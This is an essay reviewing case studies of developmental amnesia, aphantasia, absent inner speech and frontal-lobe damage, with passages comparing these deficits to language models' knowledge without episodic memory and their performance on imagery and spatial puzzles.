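On the usual account, people learn facts by first remembering events. For example, a child watches a teacher dissect a frog, and her hippocampus stores the lesson. Over time the details of that day fade, but her cortex keeps the gist, such as what a frog's heart looks like. If this were the only way to learn facts, a child who couldn't store events would have nothing to extract facts from, and she should struggle even to learn to talk.

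H.M.'s attempts to learn new words fitted this account well. Researchers tried to teach him the meanings of eight rare words, such as "manumit". Healthy people needed about seven attempts, but H.M. had not learned any of the words after 20, and the researchers estimated that he would have needed 335.

Jon, by contrast, kept acquiring general knowledge, including about his own life. He often visited the London laboratory, and normally took the lift up from the underground station. One day the lift was out of order, so he climbed 171 steps. When he arrived, he didn't remember the climb and told the researchers he had taken the lift. When they asked how he knew, he said, "I always take the lift!" He had somehow learned what usually happened without remembering the individual occasions, and he used this knowledge to fill the gap in his memory. Elward and Vargha-Khadem note that such patients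 can seem to have no memory problem.

### Did the remaining hippocampus do the work?

Endel Tulving introduced the distinction between episodic and semantic memory in 1972. Tulving and Markowitsch (1998), in *Episodic and Declarative Memory*, argue that information enters episodic memory through semantic memory, the reverse of the common account. To remember a rainy trip to London, a person must already understand what rain and London are, but they can know that the Sahara is hot without remembering a visit there. On this view, people with damaged episodic memory can still learn facts normally, while damage to semantic memory should also impair the storing of new events.

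Larry Squire and Stuart Zola disagreed. They thought that one system produces both memory for facts and memory for events, and that amnesia impairs both equally. They suggested that the three patients may have kept enough episodic memory to learn facts slowly and laboriously.

Jon has genuine memories of a very few events in his life. When researchers reminded him of these events in a brain scanner, his hippocampus was more active than when they reminded him of events he only knew had happened. This result supports both sides, because his remaining hippocampal tissue works, as Squire and Zola's explanation requires, but it seems to contribute less to what he simply knows.

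The amount of tissue lost supports Tulving's side, though not decisively. In *Developmental amnesia and its relationship to degree of hippocampal atrophy*, Isaacs, Vargha-Khadem and colleagues compared amnesic adolescents, whose hippocampi were 40% smaller than normal on average, with adolescents born preterm, whose hippocampi were 8–9% smaller. The groups had equivalent IQs but very different scores on delayed memory. Among amnesic patients, those who have lost more of the hippocampus are worse at recall but not at recognition. So the remaining tissue seems to matter much more for recall than for general intelligence or for recognition, which may be how these patients learn facts. A patient born without a hippocampus who had a normal vocabulary would settle the matter, but all the patients here have some hippocampus left.

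Duff and colleagues object to how researchers framed the question. Early studies asked whether learning facts depends on the hippocampus as learning events does. After H.M. failed to learn even one word, researchers began to ask whether amnesic people could learn any facts, and treated every success as evidence that facts don't need the hippocampus. Duff and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown fully normal learning of new facts in an amnesic patient. They also think the usual tests exaggerate the difference between memory for facts and memory for events, because a test of episodic memory measures what someone picks up in one session, while a vocabulary test measures words he may have heard thousands of times.

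### How fast they learn

These patients learn new facts slowly in the laboratory. In one study, Jon did slightly better than eight university students on a general knowledge test. The researchers then taught new facts to him and a healthy comparison group. The healthy people needed three rounds to recall the facts reliably, but after six rounds Jon could recall only half, and he sometimes missed a fact he had got right the round before.

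Twelve weeks later, the gap had almost gone because the healthy people had forgotten most of what they had learned. Jon recalled 17% of the facts from the first session and 33% from the second, compared with 20% and 41% for the healthy people. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that healthy learners rely at first on their memory of the lesson itself, and when that memory fades they are left with much the same knowledge as Jon.

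The way of teaching also matters. Elward, Limond and colleagues (2023), in *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia*, worked with Patient H, an eight-year-old boy with an IQ of 116. His score for delayed verbal memory was 54, and only about one child in a thousand would score lower. He watched short cartoons on subjects such as the Vikings, six times each, and took a quiz after every viewing. The quizzes were multiple choice for some cartoons and had open questions for others. When later tested on all of them with open questions, he got 76% right for the cartoons with multiple-choice quizzes and 35% for the others. One reason may be that a multiple-choice quiz, unlike an open question, shows the correct answer again to a child who can't recall it.

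A slow learner may still keep what he learns for a long time. In *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, Pauly-Takacs and Moulin (2025) taught the meanings of 12 abbreviations to CJ, a 15-year-old who had become amnesic after treatment for brain tumours at 11. His 11-year-old sister learned them much faster, but five years later he still knew nine and she knew three. But he could not reliably say where he had learned them. He said he knew NCP (National Car Parks) from going to the car park and had known it for nine years, although the researcher had taught it to him only weeks before. His sister remembered being taught even the abbreviations whose meanings she had forgotten.

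CJ's result needs some caution because researchers compared him with only one person, and he may have come across abbreviations like VAT again during those five years. His teachers also thought his good marks mostly reflected what he had known before he fell ill. But his slow learning and slow forgetting match what researchers found in Jon and other patients.

Knowledge gained this way may also be slightly less complete. When asked to list the features of things such as a squid, one patient wrote as many as healthy people did, but fewer about surroundings, such as that a squid lives in the ocean. Half of the comparison group had been to university, so the difference may be partly due to education.

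Duff and colleagues are right that these patients do not learn facts normally, but the patients still end up with normal knowledge, which matters more for the question of which faculties intelligence needs. A good episodic memory makes learning faster, but the cases suggest that a child can acquire normal knowledge with very little of it.

Adults may not be able to work around the damage as these children do. P.S., who suffered hippocampal damage at 40, kept her old vocabulary but was poor at learning words and famous names that appeared afterwards. In *Developmental amnesia*, Vargha-Khadem, Salmond and colleagues compared children injured before their first birthday with others injured between 6 and 14, and found much the same pattern of memory loss in both groups. So the ability to work around the damage seems to last into early adolescence. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suspect that a young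 brain organises its learning around the parts that work, while an adult brain keeps relying on the damaged ones. When they wrote, nobody had given the same tests to people injured in childhood and people injured as adults, so this remains a guess.

### What it costs them

These patients had normal knowledge but still had difficulties at school and work. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* reports that Jon, at 28, was working as a gardener's assistant and that his memory made the job difficult. Elward and colleagues write that children with developmental amnesia fall behind at school and often go into vocational training that doesn't match their interests or abilities. They add, based on anecdotal evidence, that these young people do not find fulfilling work as adults.

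Some people who grew up with damaged episodic memory do better than others. The patient H.C. finished high school and a year of technical college, though she dropped out of a cookery course after a year. *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory* reports that she had a normal number of close relationships and at 23 was engaged.

Some healthy adults cannot relive their past but have no such trouble. *Severely deficient autobiographical memory (SDAM) in healthy adults* (Palombo et al., 2015) describes three middle-aged people who hold ordinary jobs. They know what has happened to them but cannot re-experience it, as if it had happened to someone else. *Fragments of Self* (Salim, Dickson and Collings, 2026) describes a 60-year-old military veteran who had relied all his life on family and friends to tell him about his own past. He scored 95 out of 100 on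 a test of mental abilities and had no difficulty with everyday life. A scan found what was probably an air-gun pellet below his right eye, and he had no idea how it had got there.

These adults have a much milder deficit than Jon's, so they don't show that people can do perfectly well without episodic memory. They have trouble reliving events, whereas Jon could not tell whether he had climbed 171 steps that morning. Palombo and colleagues urged caution because they had only three cases and made many statistical comparisons. They also found that neither the scans nor the histories fitted developmental amnesia. These adults may be at the low end of a range that includes everyone. Together with Jon's case, theirs suggest that a person needs a usable record of recent events to do a job, but doesn't need the feeling of reliving them.

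### Knowledge without a memory of learning it

Like these patients and K.C., a language model has broad knowledge but no memory of acquiring it. When asked where it learned a fact, it may in effect make up a plausible source, as CJ did with the car park. The children's cases suggest that a model's lack of episodic memory is a good reason to doubt its account of where it learned a fact, but no reason to doubt that it knows the fact.

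The children also learned from far less material than a model does. CJ mastered his 12 abbreviations in three weekly sessions, with at most five rounds of practice in each. That is slow for a teenager, but a model learns from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

The children also did not need anyone to choose what they should learn. Patient H could not remember what his teacher had told him to do, but he learned the names of many Pokémon characters because he was interested in them. Jon kept up with world events through newspapers and television. He also learned facts about himself, such as that he always took the lift. A model with frozen weights does not learn its own habits from conversations alone.

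The children went on learning for years. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reports tests of H.C. at 11, 14 and 22. Her memory for events was very poor each time, but her general knowledge and school attainment kept growing within the normal range.

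## People who cannot form mental images or hear inner speech

People can lack a mental ability for decades without finding out, unlike Jon and Beth, whose forgetting was obvious to anyone who lived with them. Mac Shine, a neuroscientist in Sydney, was discussing hallucinations with colleagues in 2013 when he mentioned that he sees "absolutely nothing" with his eyes closed, and he learned from their surprise that he was unusual. Shine has aphantasia, the inability to form mental images at will. Many people discover it through a chance conversation or an article, according to Scientific American's *Many people don’t see mental images. The reason offers clues to consciousness*. The neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues coined the word in 2015 from *phantasia*, Aristotle's term for the mind's eye.

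Researchers usually identify aphantasia with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ). It asks people to picture 16 things, such as the outline of a friend's face, and to rate each image from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision), so totals run from 16 to 80. Wright, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities*, pooled the answers of 9,063 people. Of these, 0.9% had the minimum score of 16, and 3.3% scored between 17 and 32, which means vague and dim images at best. Another 6.1% reported images about as vivid as sight. When the team recruited its own 3,049 participants, the advertisements did not mention imagery, so that people who already knew their imagery was unusual would not be more likely to sign up.

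A complete absence of imagery may be rarer than that. In a Japanese survey, *Diversity of aphantasia revealed by multiple assessments of visual imagery*, only 2 of 2,871 people scored 16, though 3.6% scored between 17 and 32. In both surveys, about 4% of people had weak or absent imagery. Results also depend on how researchers ask. Wright and colleagues cite an American survey in which 8.9% of people seemed to have aphantasia based on a single question, but only 1.5% did based on the full questionnaire.

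### A man who lost his mind's eye

Most people with aphantasia have had it all their lives, but MX, a quantity surveyor, suddenly lost his imagery after a procedure to widen the arteries of his heart. He had used imagery throughout his working life, and could no longer picture his wife's face. *Loss of imagery phenomenology with intact visuo-spatial task performance* (Zeman et al., 2010) reports that he did well on standard tests of perception, visual memory and even visual imagery. His brain activity was normal when he looked at famous faces in a scanner. When he tried to imagine the faces, he had less activity than other people towards the back of the brain and more in the frontal regions.

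MX's loss of imagery showed in a mental rotation test, in which a person looks at drawings of two figures built from cubes and decides whether they are the same figure seen from different angles. The larger the angle between them, the longer most people take, as if they were turning a picture in their heads at a steady speed. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* (Logie, 2023) reports this pattern in ten people matched with MX for age and occupation. MX took longer at 40 degrees than at zero, but his times hardly changed from there to 160 degrees. He was as accurate as the others, so someone who looked only at his answers would have concluded that his imagery was intact. He told the researchers that he compared the angles of the two drawings by eye, a slower method whose speed does not depend on how far apart the figures are.

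Zhao, Della Sala and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Transformation in Mental Rotation Tasks in Aphantasia*, tested him again at 71. His IQ was 136, and he got the lowest possible score on a longer version of the VVIQ. His response times on the cube figures were still irregular. His accuracy was again normal, but this means less than it did in 2010 because he got 61% right and the comparison group got 66%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

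The team also gave him an easier test. One of the letters F, L, P and R appeared for half a second, tilted by up to 150 degrees, and he had to say whether it was normal or a mirror image. He was right on 96% of normal letters and 94% of mirrored ones, almost the same as the eleven men in the comparison group, and this time he did take longer when the letter was tilted further. Electrodes on the scalp measured a change in voltage that starts about 350 milliseconds after a letter appears and grows with the angle, which researchers treat as a sign of mental rotation. MX showed this change for normal letters but not for mirrored ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that he could draw on a lifetime's memory of normal letters. He may have used another method for mirrored letters, but the electrode signal is averaged over many trials, so a process that started at a different moment each time could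 disappear from it.

### Evidence that the difference is real

Two people might have the same experience but describe it differently, one as "vivid" and the other as "vague". Researchers therefore looked for a test that does not rely on description. If one eye sees red stripes and the other sees green ones, a person sees the two patterns alternate instead of blending. Joel Pearson, a neuroscientist in Sydney, found that someone who has just imagined the red pattern is more likely to see the red one first. In *The blind mind* (2018), Rebecca Keogh and Pearson tested 15 people who said they had aphantasia and found almost none of this effect. *Revisiting the blind mind* later reported the same result in more than fifty such people.

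Involuntary reactions fit this result. Most people's pupils narrow when they imagine a bright light, but the pupils of people with aphantasia do not. People with aphantasia also sweat less than others when reading frightening stories, though *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, a 2025 study, notes that frightening pictures affect them as much as they affect other people. These differences would be hard to explain as just an unusual way of answering questionnaires.

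Bainbridge, Pounder and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Aphantasia through drawing*, showed photographs of three rooms for ten seconds each to 61 people with aphantasia (the absence of mental imagery) and 52 with typical imagery. The participants drew the rooms from memory with a computer mouse, and later copied the photographs while looking at them. Another 2,795 people scored the drawings online. From memory, the people with aphantasia drew fewer objects, used less colour and relied more on written labels. But they placed the objects they did remember just as accurately, and they made fewer errors. The two groups' copies did not differ, so poor drawing or lack of effort cannot explain the differences in the drawings from memory.

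Bainbridge's team recruited its participants with aphantasia from online forums about the condition, so many of them probably knew what the researchers expected. That might have led some to draw less, but it would hardly have made them put the furniture they did draw in the right places.

The most recent evidence comes from brain decoding, in which researchers train an algorithm to work out from a scan what a person is seeing, hearing or imagining. Giulia Cabbai, a neuroscientist in London, and her colleagues played people sounds such as a dog barking. The algorithm could identify the sound from activity in the visual cortex, even in people with aphantasia who saw nothing in their mind's eye. When the team asked people with aphantasia to visualise the source of the sound, the algorithm could no longer identify it. Pearson's group could decode brain activity when people with aphantasia tried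 to imagine stripes, though the patterns differed from those of typical imagers. In *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), a UNSW announcement, Pearson says that imagery depends on how brain activity "is formatted into something we can actually experience".

The two results conflict on what happens when people with aphantasia try to form an image, and neither shows that the brain contains a picture. A decoder picks up any reliable difference between two conditions. For example, if thinking of upright stripes directs attention differently from thinking of slanted ones, the decoder might detect that difference.

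### What people without imagery lose and keep

The clearest deficit in people with aphantasia is in memory for their own lives. The 2025 review *Missing images* reports that they recall fewer details of past events, including non-visual details such as the time, the place and their emotions. Their memories resemble those of the healthy adults in Palombo's study who could not relive their past. Dawes, Keogh and colleagues (2020) found in *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia* that they also describe imagined future events less vividly, and that many have weak imagery for other senses.

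Aphantasia may have social disadvantages. Zeman, Digard and colleagues (2026), in *Rendering aphantasia into the social realm*, list studies in which people with aphantasia were less absorbed by fiction, felt less empathy when someone merely described an accident, and were slower to recognise emotions in others. They suggest that mental images help people share experiences. The findings are associations, and they stress that there are many exceptions.

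*Real-world implications of aphantasia* reports that eyewitnesses with aphantasia recall less of what they saw but are no less accurate. *Individuals with congenital aphantasia show no significant neuropsychological deficits* (Pounder, Jacob and colleagues, 2022) reports no significant impairment on memory tasks that supposedly require imagery. People with aphantasia don't report trouble understanding language either. They also know what things look like. For example, they remember that spinach is a darker green than lettuce, as the neuroscientist Jianghao Liu says in *Aphantasia* (Bartolomeo), a Paris research institute's announcement.

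Many people with aphantasia have demanding careers. Ed Catmull, who co-founded the animation studio Pixar, and Blake Ross, who co-created the Firefox browser, both have it. The cognitive neuroscientist Sarah Shomstein found out that she has it only after earning her doctorate. She told National Geographic that she can imagine complex things, but everything is black: "I have a concept, I mentalize it."

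In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton was astonished that most of the scientists he questioned said they had no mental imagery. More recently, *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* reports that people with aphantasia are more likely to work in science or mathematics, and people with very vivid imagery in creative professions. The evidence comes from people who wrote to Zeman after reading about his work, so we can't tell much from it about how large the difference is in the whole population. It also doesn't show that lacking imagery helps anyone do science, since people without it may just find the arts less appealing.

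### Unconscious images or another strategy

If people with aphantasia can do tasks that seem to require imagery, they may be using images without being aware of them. According to Blomkvist's *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?*, the philosopher Bence Nanay defines mental imagery as a perceptual representation that sensory input does not directly trigger. By this definition, a person can have an image without experiencing it. Matthias Michel, Jorge Morales and two colleagues compared aphantasia to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they cannot see.

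The decoding results are the best evidence that people with aphantasia have unconscious imagery. The binocular-rivalry results are the best evidence against it, because an unconscious image good enough for comparing two rotated figures should also influence which stripes a person sees, and there is apparently no such influence. Scholz (2025), in *Mental imagery through the lens of aphantasia*, reviews the evidence on both sides and concludes that people with aphantasia do not have unconscious imagery. The preprint *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* argues the same from brain activity. Blomkvist thinks the question is still open.

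Zhao and colleagues also argue that if MX had formed images without being aware of them, the electrical sign of mental rotation should have appeared for mirrored letters as well as normal ones. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on data from one man and on a signal that can disappear for other reasons.

The other explanation is that people with aphantasia solve the tasks without mental images. In *Why Successful Performance in Imagery Tasks Does Not Require the Manipulation of Mental Imagery*, Park (2019) argues from MX's case and from Keogh and Pearson's results that people can pass such tasks by reasoning about descriptions. A person might note that one figure has two cubes sticking out to the left of a long arm, and check whether the other does. Many people with aphantasia say they use verbal strategies, though people are not very good at knowing how their own minds work.

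The philosopher Ian Phillips, who considers himself aphantasic, argues instead in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia* that many people with aphantasia lack images of objects, with their colours and brightness, but can still imagine where things are and how they move. This would explain why they fail the rivalry test, which uses coloured patterns, and why their pupils do not react to an imaginary light. It would also explain why they can do mental rotation and why Bainbridge's participants put the furniture in the right places. It also fits the self-reports in *The blind mind*, where people with aphantasia rated their object imagery well below average and their spatial imagery above average.

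Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman draw a similar distinction by analogy with video games, in which a physics engine calculates how objects move and separate graphics software draws them on the screen. They propose that people with aphantasia have a working physics engine but broken graphics.

Whether people with aphantasia show that intelligence can do without imagery depends on which explanation is right. If they have unconscious images, they still have the faculty, and their success is not evidence that a mind can do without it. If they reason from descriptions, a human mind can do many supposedly visual tasks with no imagery. On Phillips's account, a person can do without mental pictures but might still need a sense of space, and the people discussed here don't show what happens without one.

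The strongest evidence for another strategy comes from MX, whose response times show directly that he did not rotate the cube figures as other people do. There is probably no single strategy, since he seems to have used one method for normal letters and another for cubes. Logie also compared healthy people who rated their imagery as strong with people who had little or none, and found that the two groups used partly different brain areas for the same rotation task. The people with little or no imagery were slower overall, and beyond about 100 degrees their response times no longer clearly rose with the angle.

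### People with little inner speech

Solving a visual problem in words depends on inner speech. People differ in this too, and some say they rarely or never hear a voice in their heads. Google DeepMind's taxonomy lists generating thoughts among the abilities to test, but people's thoughts evidently do not all take the same form.

In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (2024), Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. They proposed the name anendophasia for a lack of inner speech. The people with little inner speech were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of two pictured objects, such as a sock and a clock, rhyme. But they were just as good at switching between two tasks, which psychologists had thought people do partly by reminding themselves in words what comes next. Some said they used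 other reminders, such as tapping a different finger for each task. The groups also did not differ in how much the category of a picture affected their judgements about it.

The gap in memory and rhyming disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud during the test. They had compensated by using audible speech in place of inner speech. Their difficulty is small compared with K.F.'s loss of nearly all his verbal span.

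Nedergaard and Lupyan's evidence is weaker than the evidence on aphantasia. They sorted people by questionnaire, and people who report little inner speech may still have some. The rhyming result is some evidence that the answers reflect a real difference, but inner speech has no test comparable to the rivalry test for imagery. The study suggests that people can switch between tasks without a running commentary in words. It does not show that people can reason without language, because someone who hears no inner voice may still use language in a form they do not experience as sound.

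### Language models on imagery puzzles

A language model has the reverse of MX's problem. It can produce pages of words before it answers, but nobody designed it to form mental images. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) tested whether words are enough to solve a kind of puzzle that psychologists introduced in 1989. Many have held that people can solve these puzzles only by forming a mental image. One puzzle in the study asks people to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella.

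McCarty and Morales used 12 of the original puzzles and wrote 48 new ones, so that most of them could not have been in the models' training data. They played recordings of the instructions to 100 adults, each of whom did 15 puzzles without drawing. Several models received the same instructions as text. Because a shape can look like more than one thing, 376 other people rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer fitted a drawing of the final shape. McCarty and Morales also rated the answers and averaged their ratings with the others.

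| | Mean score (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 (open-weight) | 1.58 |

The best model beat the average person by a little over half a standard deviation. McCarty and Morales say that o3 also beat people, but its p-value of 0.0067 is above the threshold of 0.0028 that they set to account for multiple comparisons. People gave 54 answers along the lines of "I don't know", and the models gave none.

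GPT-5's score fell from 3.35 to 2.04 when the researchers cut its reasoning to a minimum, so much of a model's performance seems to come from the text it writes before it answers. o3's score dropped to 2.77 when it had to generate an image at each step and use it. Image generators often make mistakes when they combine shapes, so the drop may be due more to poor drawings than to pictures being unhelpful.

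Among the human participants, questionnaire scores for imagery did not predict success on the puzzles. The only participant with no imagery came fifth out of 100, while four of the seven with the most vivid imagery came in the bottom quarter. One person's answers to 15 puzzles are too little evidence to conclude that aphantasia is an advantage, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these puzzles require conscious mental images.

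McCarty and Morales consider three ways a model might solve the puzzles. It might reason purely from text, reason in a language-like format that includes information learned from images during training, or manipulate something like an internal picture. They think the third is unlikely because models are poor at composing images. They cannot tell from their data which of the first two is right, since they don't know how companies built the best models. The open model Qwen 3 VL, which had trained on images, scored 1.99 and the text-only Qwen 3 scored 1.58, but the difference was not statistically significant.

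Later evidence suggests that learning from images helps at least some models answer questions that contain only text. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed certain patterns of internal activity in two versions of Qwen3-VL while the models answered such questions. When asked what a scene looks like from another viewpoint, the models still gave complete, well-formed answers 99% of the time, but more of the answers were wrong. A model that is given a question only in words may therefore still rely on something it learned from pictures, so its success does not show that language alone is enough.

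Models do much worse on other spatial tasks. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), they got between 3.5% and 40.1% right on a task that required imagining a scene rotated by 90 degrees. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) hypothesizes that language models have a functional "aphantasia", meaning they have no internal way of simulating what they would see. Models still failed when the researchers gave them an external tool that could hold and rotate a three-dimensional object. The researchers attribute these failures to a lack of basic skills, such as tracking depth and movement.

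If they are right, aphantasia is a misleading comparison. MX had lost his mental images but could still see normally, and he solved the cube puzzles by looking at the drawings more carefully. Shine plays sports and draws diagrams of the brain. A model that cannot use a view of a rotating object even when a tool supplies one has a problem with perception or spatial reasoning, which people with aphantasia do not have.

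### What a passed imagery task shows

To conclude that a task doesn't require imagery, researchers need independent evidence that the person or system that passed it lacks imagery. The rivalry and pupil tests provide some of this evidence for people with aphantasia. No one has an equivalent test for language models, so a model's success on the umbrella puzzle doesn't show whether it has anything that should be called imagery.

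Other studies of models make the same distinction. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) describes a test in which text-only models wrote plans for pictures and separate software drew them. Some plans contained visual structure that was still present in the finished picture, but the paper calls this "not evidence of private mental imagery".

How someone solves a task matters most when predicting what else they can do. MX's accuracy on the cubes suggested that nothing had changed, but his response times showed that he was comparing angles by eye. Someone who works that way would presumably struggle if the drawings disappeared before he had finished. A comparable check for a model would be to change the puzzle in a way that should not affect a mental picture but would disrupt a verbal description, such as describing the same shape in an unfamiliar order. A tester who recorded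 only the final score on letter puzzles would have had little reason to expect models to fail at turning a scene by 90 degrees.

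## Frontal-lobe patients who score well on tests and cannot run their lives

H.M. could not look after himself because he forgot almost everything that happened to him. An accountant known as EVR had an above-average memory and an IQ over 130, higher than about 98% of people's, but he could not run his life either. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described him in *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation* (1985).

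Before his brain surgery, EVR was happily married with two children and a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*. He was also prudent and responsible at home and at work, as Schneider and Koenigs (2017) note in a review of similar cases. When he was 35, surgeons removed a large tumour from beneath his frontal lobes, which lie behind the forehead, and the operation damaged the lower and inner parts of both lobes.

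After he recovered, he put his money into a risky business with a partner of doubtful reputation and went bankrupt. He then went through several jobs. Employers had no complaint about his skills or manners but dismissed him for being late and disorganised. His wife divorced him, he soon remarried, and his second wife divorced him too. He ended up living with his parents.

Small choices were also hard for him. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more. He would go over the menu, the seating plan and the atmosphere of each place, drive there to see how busy it was, and still not decide.

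EVR also did well on tests for frontal damage, such as verbal fluency, in which people list as many words as they can that begin with a certain letter. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio checked whether he had lost his knowledge of how people ought to behave. They gave him stories about awkward social situations and asked him to think of ways out, predict the consequences and judge moral dilemmas. He did at least as well as healthy people.

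Clinicians call this pattern the frontal lobe paradox, or the dissociation between knowing and doing. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* suggests that such patients do well in a clinician's office because the tasks there have clear rules and everyday problems don't. An examiner decides what the problem is, says when to start and knows what counts as an answer. EVR had to do all of this himself when he chose a restaurant.

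Damasio thought instead that emotions normally rule out most options before a person starts to reason, and that EVR had lost this help. His group tested the idea in 1994 with a card game. Two of the four decks pay $100 a card but bring losses of $1,250 per ten cards, so a player loses $250 on every ten. The other two pay only $50 a card but bring losses of $250 per ten cards, so a player gains $250. Healthy people gradually moved to the decks with smaller payments, while patients with damage like EVR's kept choosing the losing decks.

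But the game may only measure whether a player can give up an early preference, since the bad decks look better until their losses start. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards in 2005 so that the losses showed up early, patients with this damage did as well as healthy people. These patients may therefore have trouble changing their minds, which would not explain why EVR spent hours unable to make a choice.

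### Errands and six small tasks

Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess gave two tests to three people whose head injuries involved the front part of the frontal lobes (*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, 1991). In these tests, nobody tells the patient what to do next.

The Multiple Errands Test takes place in a shopping street near the National Hospital in London. Most of the patient's errands are trivial, such as buying a brown loaf, but one is to be at a certain place 15 minutes after starting. The patient must also find out four facts, such as the price of a pound of tomatoes and the coldest place in Britain the day before, and send them on a postcard. The rules are to spend as little money as possible, to enter a shop only to buy something, and to use only things bought on the street, apart from a watch. The patient may do the errands in any order. Going into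 a greengrocer's just to check the price of tomatoes breaks a rule, so planning ahead helps.

The Six Element Test takes 15 minutes at a desk. It has two sets of each of three kinds of task: dictating an account of a journey, writing down the names of pictured objects and doing simple sums. The patient has to do part of all six sets but may not do two sets of the same kind in a row. Nobody could finish everything in the time, and earlier items in a set earn more points than later ones.

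The best strategy is to spend about two and a half minutes on each set. Suppose the items in a set are worth 10 points, then 9, then 8 and so on, and someone has time for 18 items. Three items from each of the six sets would earn 6 × (10 + 9 + 8) = 162 points. Nine items from each of two sets would earn 2 × (10 + 9 + … + 2) = 108, so a person who works just as fast but forgets to switch sets loses a third of the points.

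All three patients did very badly on both tests, typically because they spent too long on individual tasks. In the street they also broke more rules and ran the errands less efficiently than healthy people did. Yet all three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a range of standard tests for frontal damage.

Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They argued that the patients formed intentions normally but could not bring them back to mind later without an external reminder. In ordinary conversation or on an IQ test, the next question serves as that reminder, but a page of sums has no reminder to switch to naming pictures.

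If this is right, an external reminder should help, and there is some evidence that it does. In a similar test by Tom Manly and colleagues (2002), patients with brain injuries had 15 minutes to try five jobs a hotel employee might do, such as sorting coins and proofreading a leaflet. The patients did worse than healthy people, but they did about as well when the researchers played tones at random moments to make them think about what they were doing. J.C.'s watch alarm did much the same for him, although he had lost his memory and kept his ability to plan.

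J.C. and EVR form a rough double dissociation. J.C. could not form new memories but ran his own life, while EVR had a good memory but could not run his. The comparison is rough because nobody gave the two men the same tests, and because J.C., as a self-employed craftsman, could arrange his work to suit himself more easily than EVR could as an accountant.

### An architect who could not start designing

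In *Role of the right prefrontal cortex in ill-structured planning* (2000), Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman studied P.F., an experienced architect with damage to the right side of the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe. They asked him to redesign their laboratory space and gave the same task to a control, another architect of similar age and education. They asked both men to think aloud, and divided their work into phases. A designer first works out what the problem is, then sketches rough ideas, refines one of them, and finally settles the details.

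P.F. used his knowledge of architecture skilfully to work out what the laboratory needed, so he had not lost his expertise. But he could not turn that analysis into a design. He made no preliminary sketches until two-thirds of the way through the session, and then drew three separate fragments, which he did not develop or combine. The drawings did not use the general ideas from his analysis, and he never got as far as the details. The other architect went through all the phases.

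Rough sketches require a person to work with a vague idea that could still become several different things. Goel and Grafman suggested that the right prefrontal cortex supports this way of thinking, and that P.F. could think only in more definite terms. One patient and one control are weak evidence for that, because healthy architects also differ from one another, but later research on a larger group found something similar. Patients with damage near the front tip of the right frontal lobe did poorly on realistic planning tasks and approached them too concretely. They did normally on tower puzzles, in which a person rearranges discs on pegs to match a pattern. These puzzles require planning several moves ahead, but the goal and the permitted moves are fixed.

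In 1997, Goel, Grafman and three colleagues asked ten patients with prefrontal damage and ten healthy people to plan the finances of a young couple who wanted to buy a house, send their children to college and retire. The patients handled individual steps normally but struggled with the plan as a whole. They found it hard to decide how much effort each part deserved, to judge their own progress, and to accept that the task had no right answer or official end. They stopped before they had met all the goals, and they rarely tried to negotiate the constraints, for example by suggesting that the couple buy the house a few years later.

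### The loss that IQ tests missed

These patients are much less surprising if a standard IQ test can miss a loss of general ability. Such tests include vocabulary and general knowledge, which people learn before the injury and tend to keep after it. John Duncan, Burgess and Hazel Emslie made this objection in *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (1995). They gave three patients with frontal damage and very high IQs a test of fluid intelligence that used puzzles with abstract shapes. All three scored more than 20 points lower on it than on the standard test.

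Some drop is normal, because people picked for an unusually high score on one test tend to score closer to average on another. If the two tests correlate at 0.8, healthy people with an IQ of 130 on the standard battery will average 124 on the other test (100 + 0.8 × 30), with a standard deviation of 9 (15 × √(1 − 0.8²)). A patient with that IQ who scored 105 on the other test would be about two standard deviations below the average for healthy people with the same IQ. Chance might produce one such patient but is unlikely to produce three.

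Duncan also found that failure to act on known rules is common in people with low fluid intelligence and no brain injury. In a 1996 study, he and his colleagues showed people two streams of letters and digits and asked them to read out the letters on one side. Near the end, a plus or minus sign told them which side to read next. Some people ignored the sign but could still repeat the rule correctly afterwards. Duncan called this goal neglect and found it mostly in patients with frontal damage and in healthy people who scored well below average on fluid intelligence.

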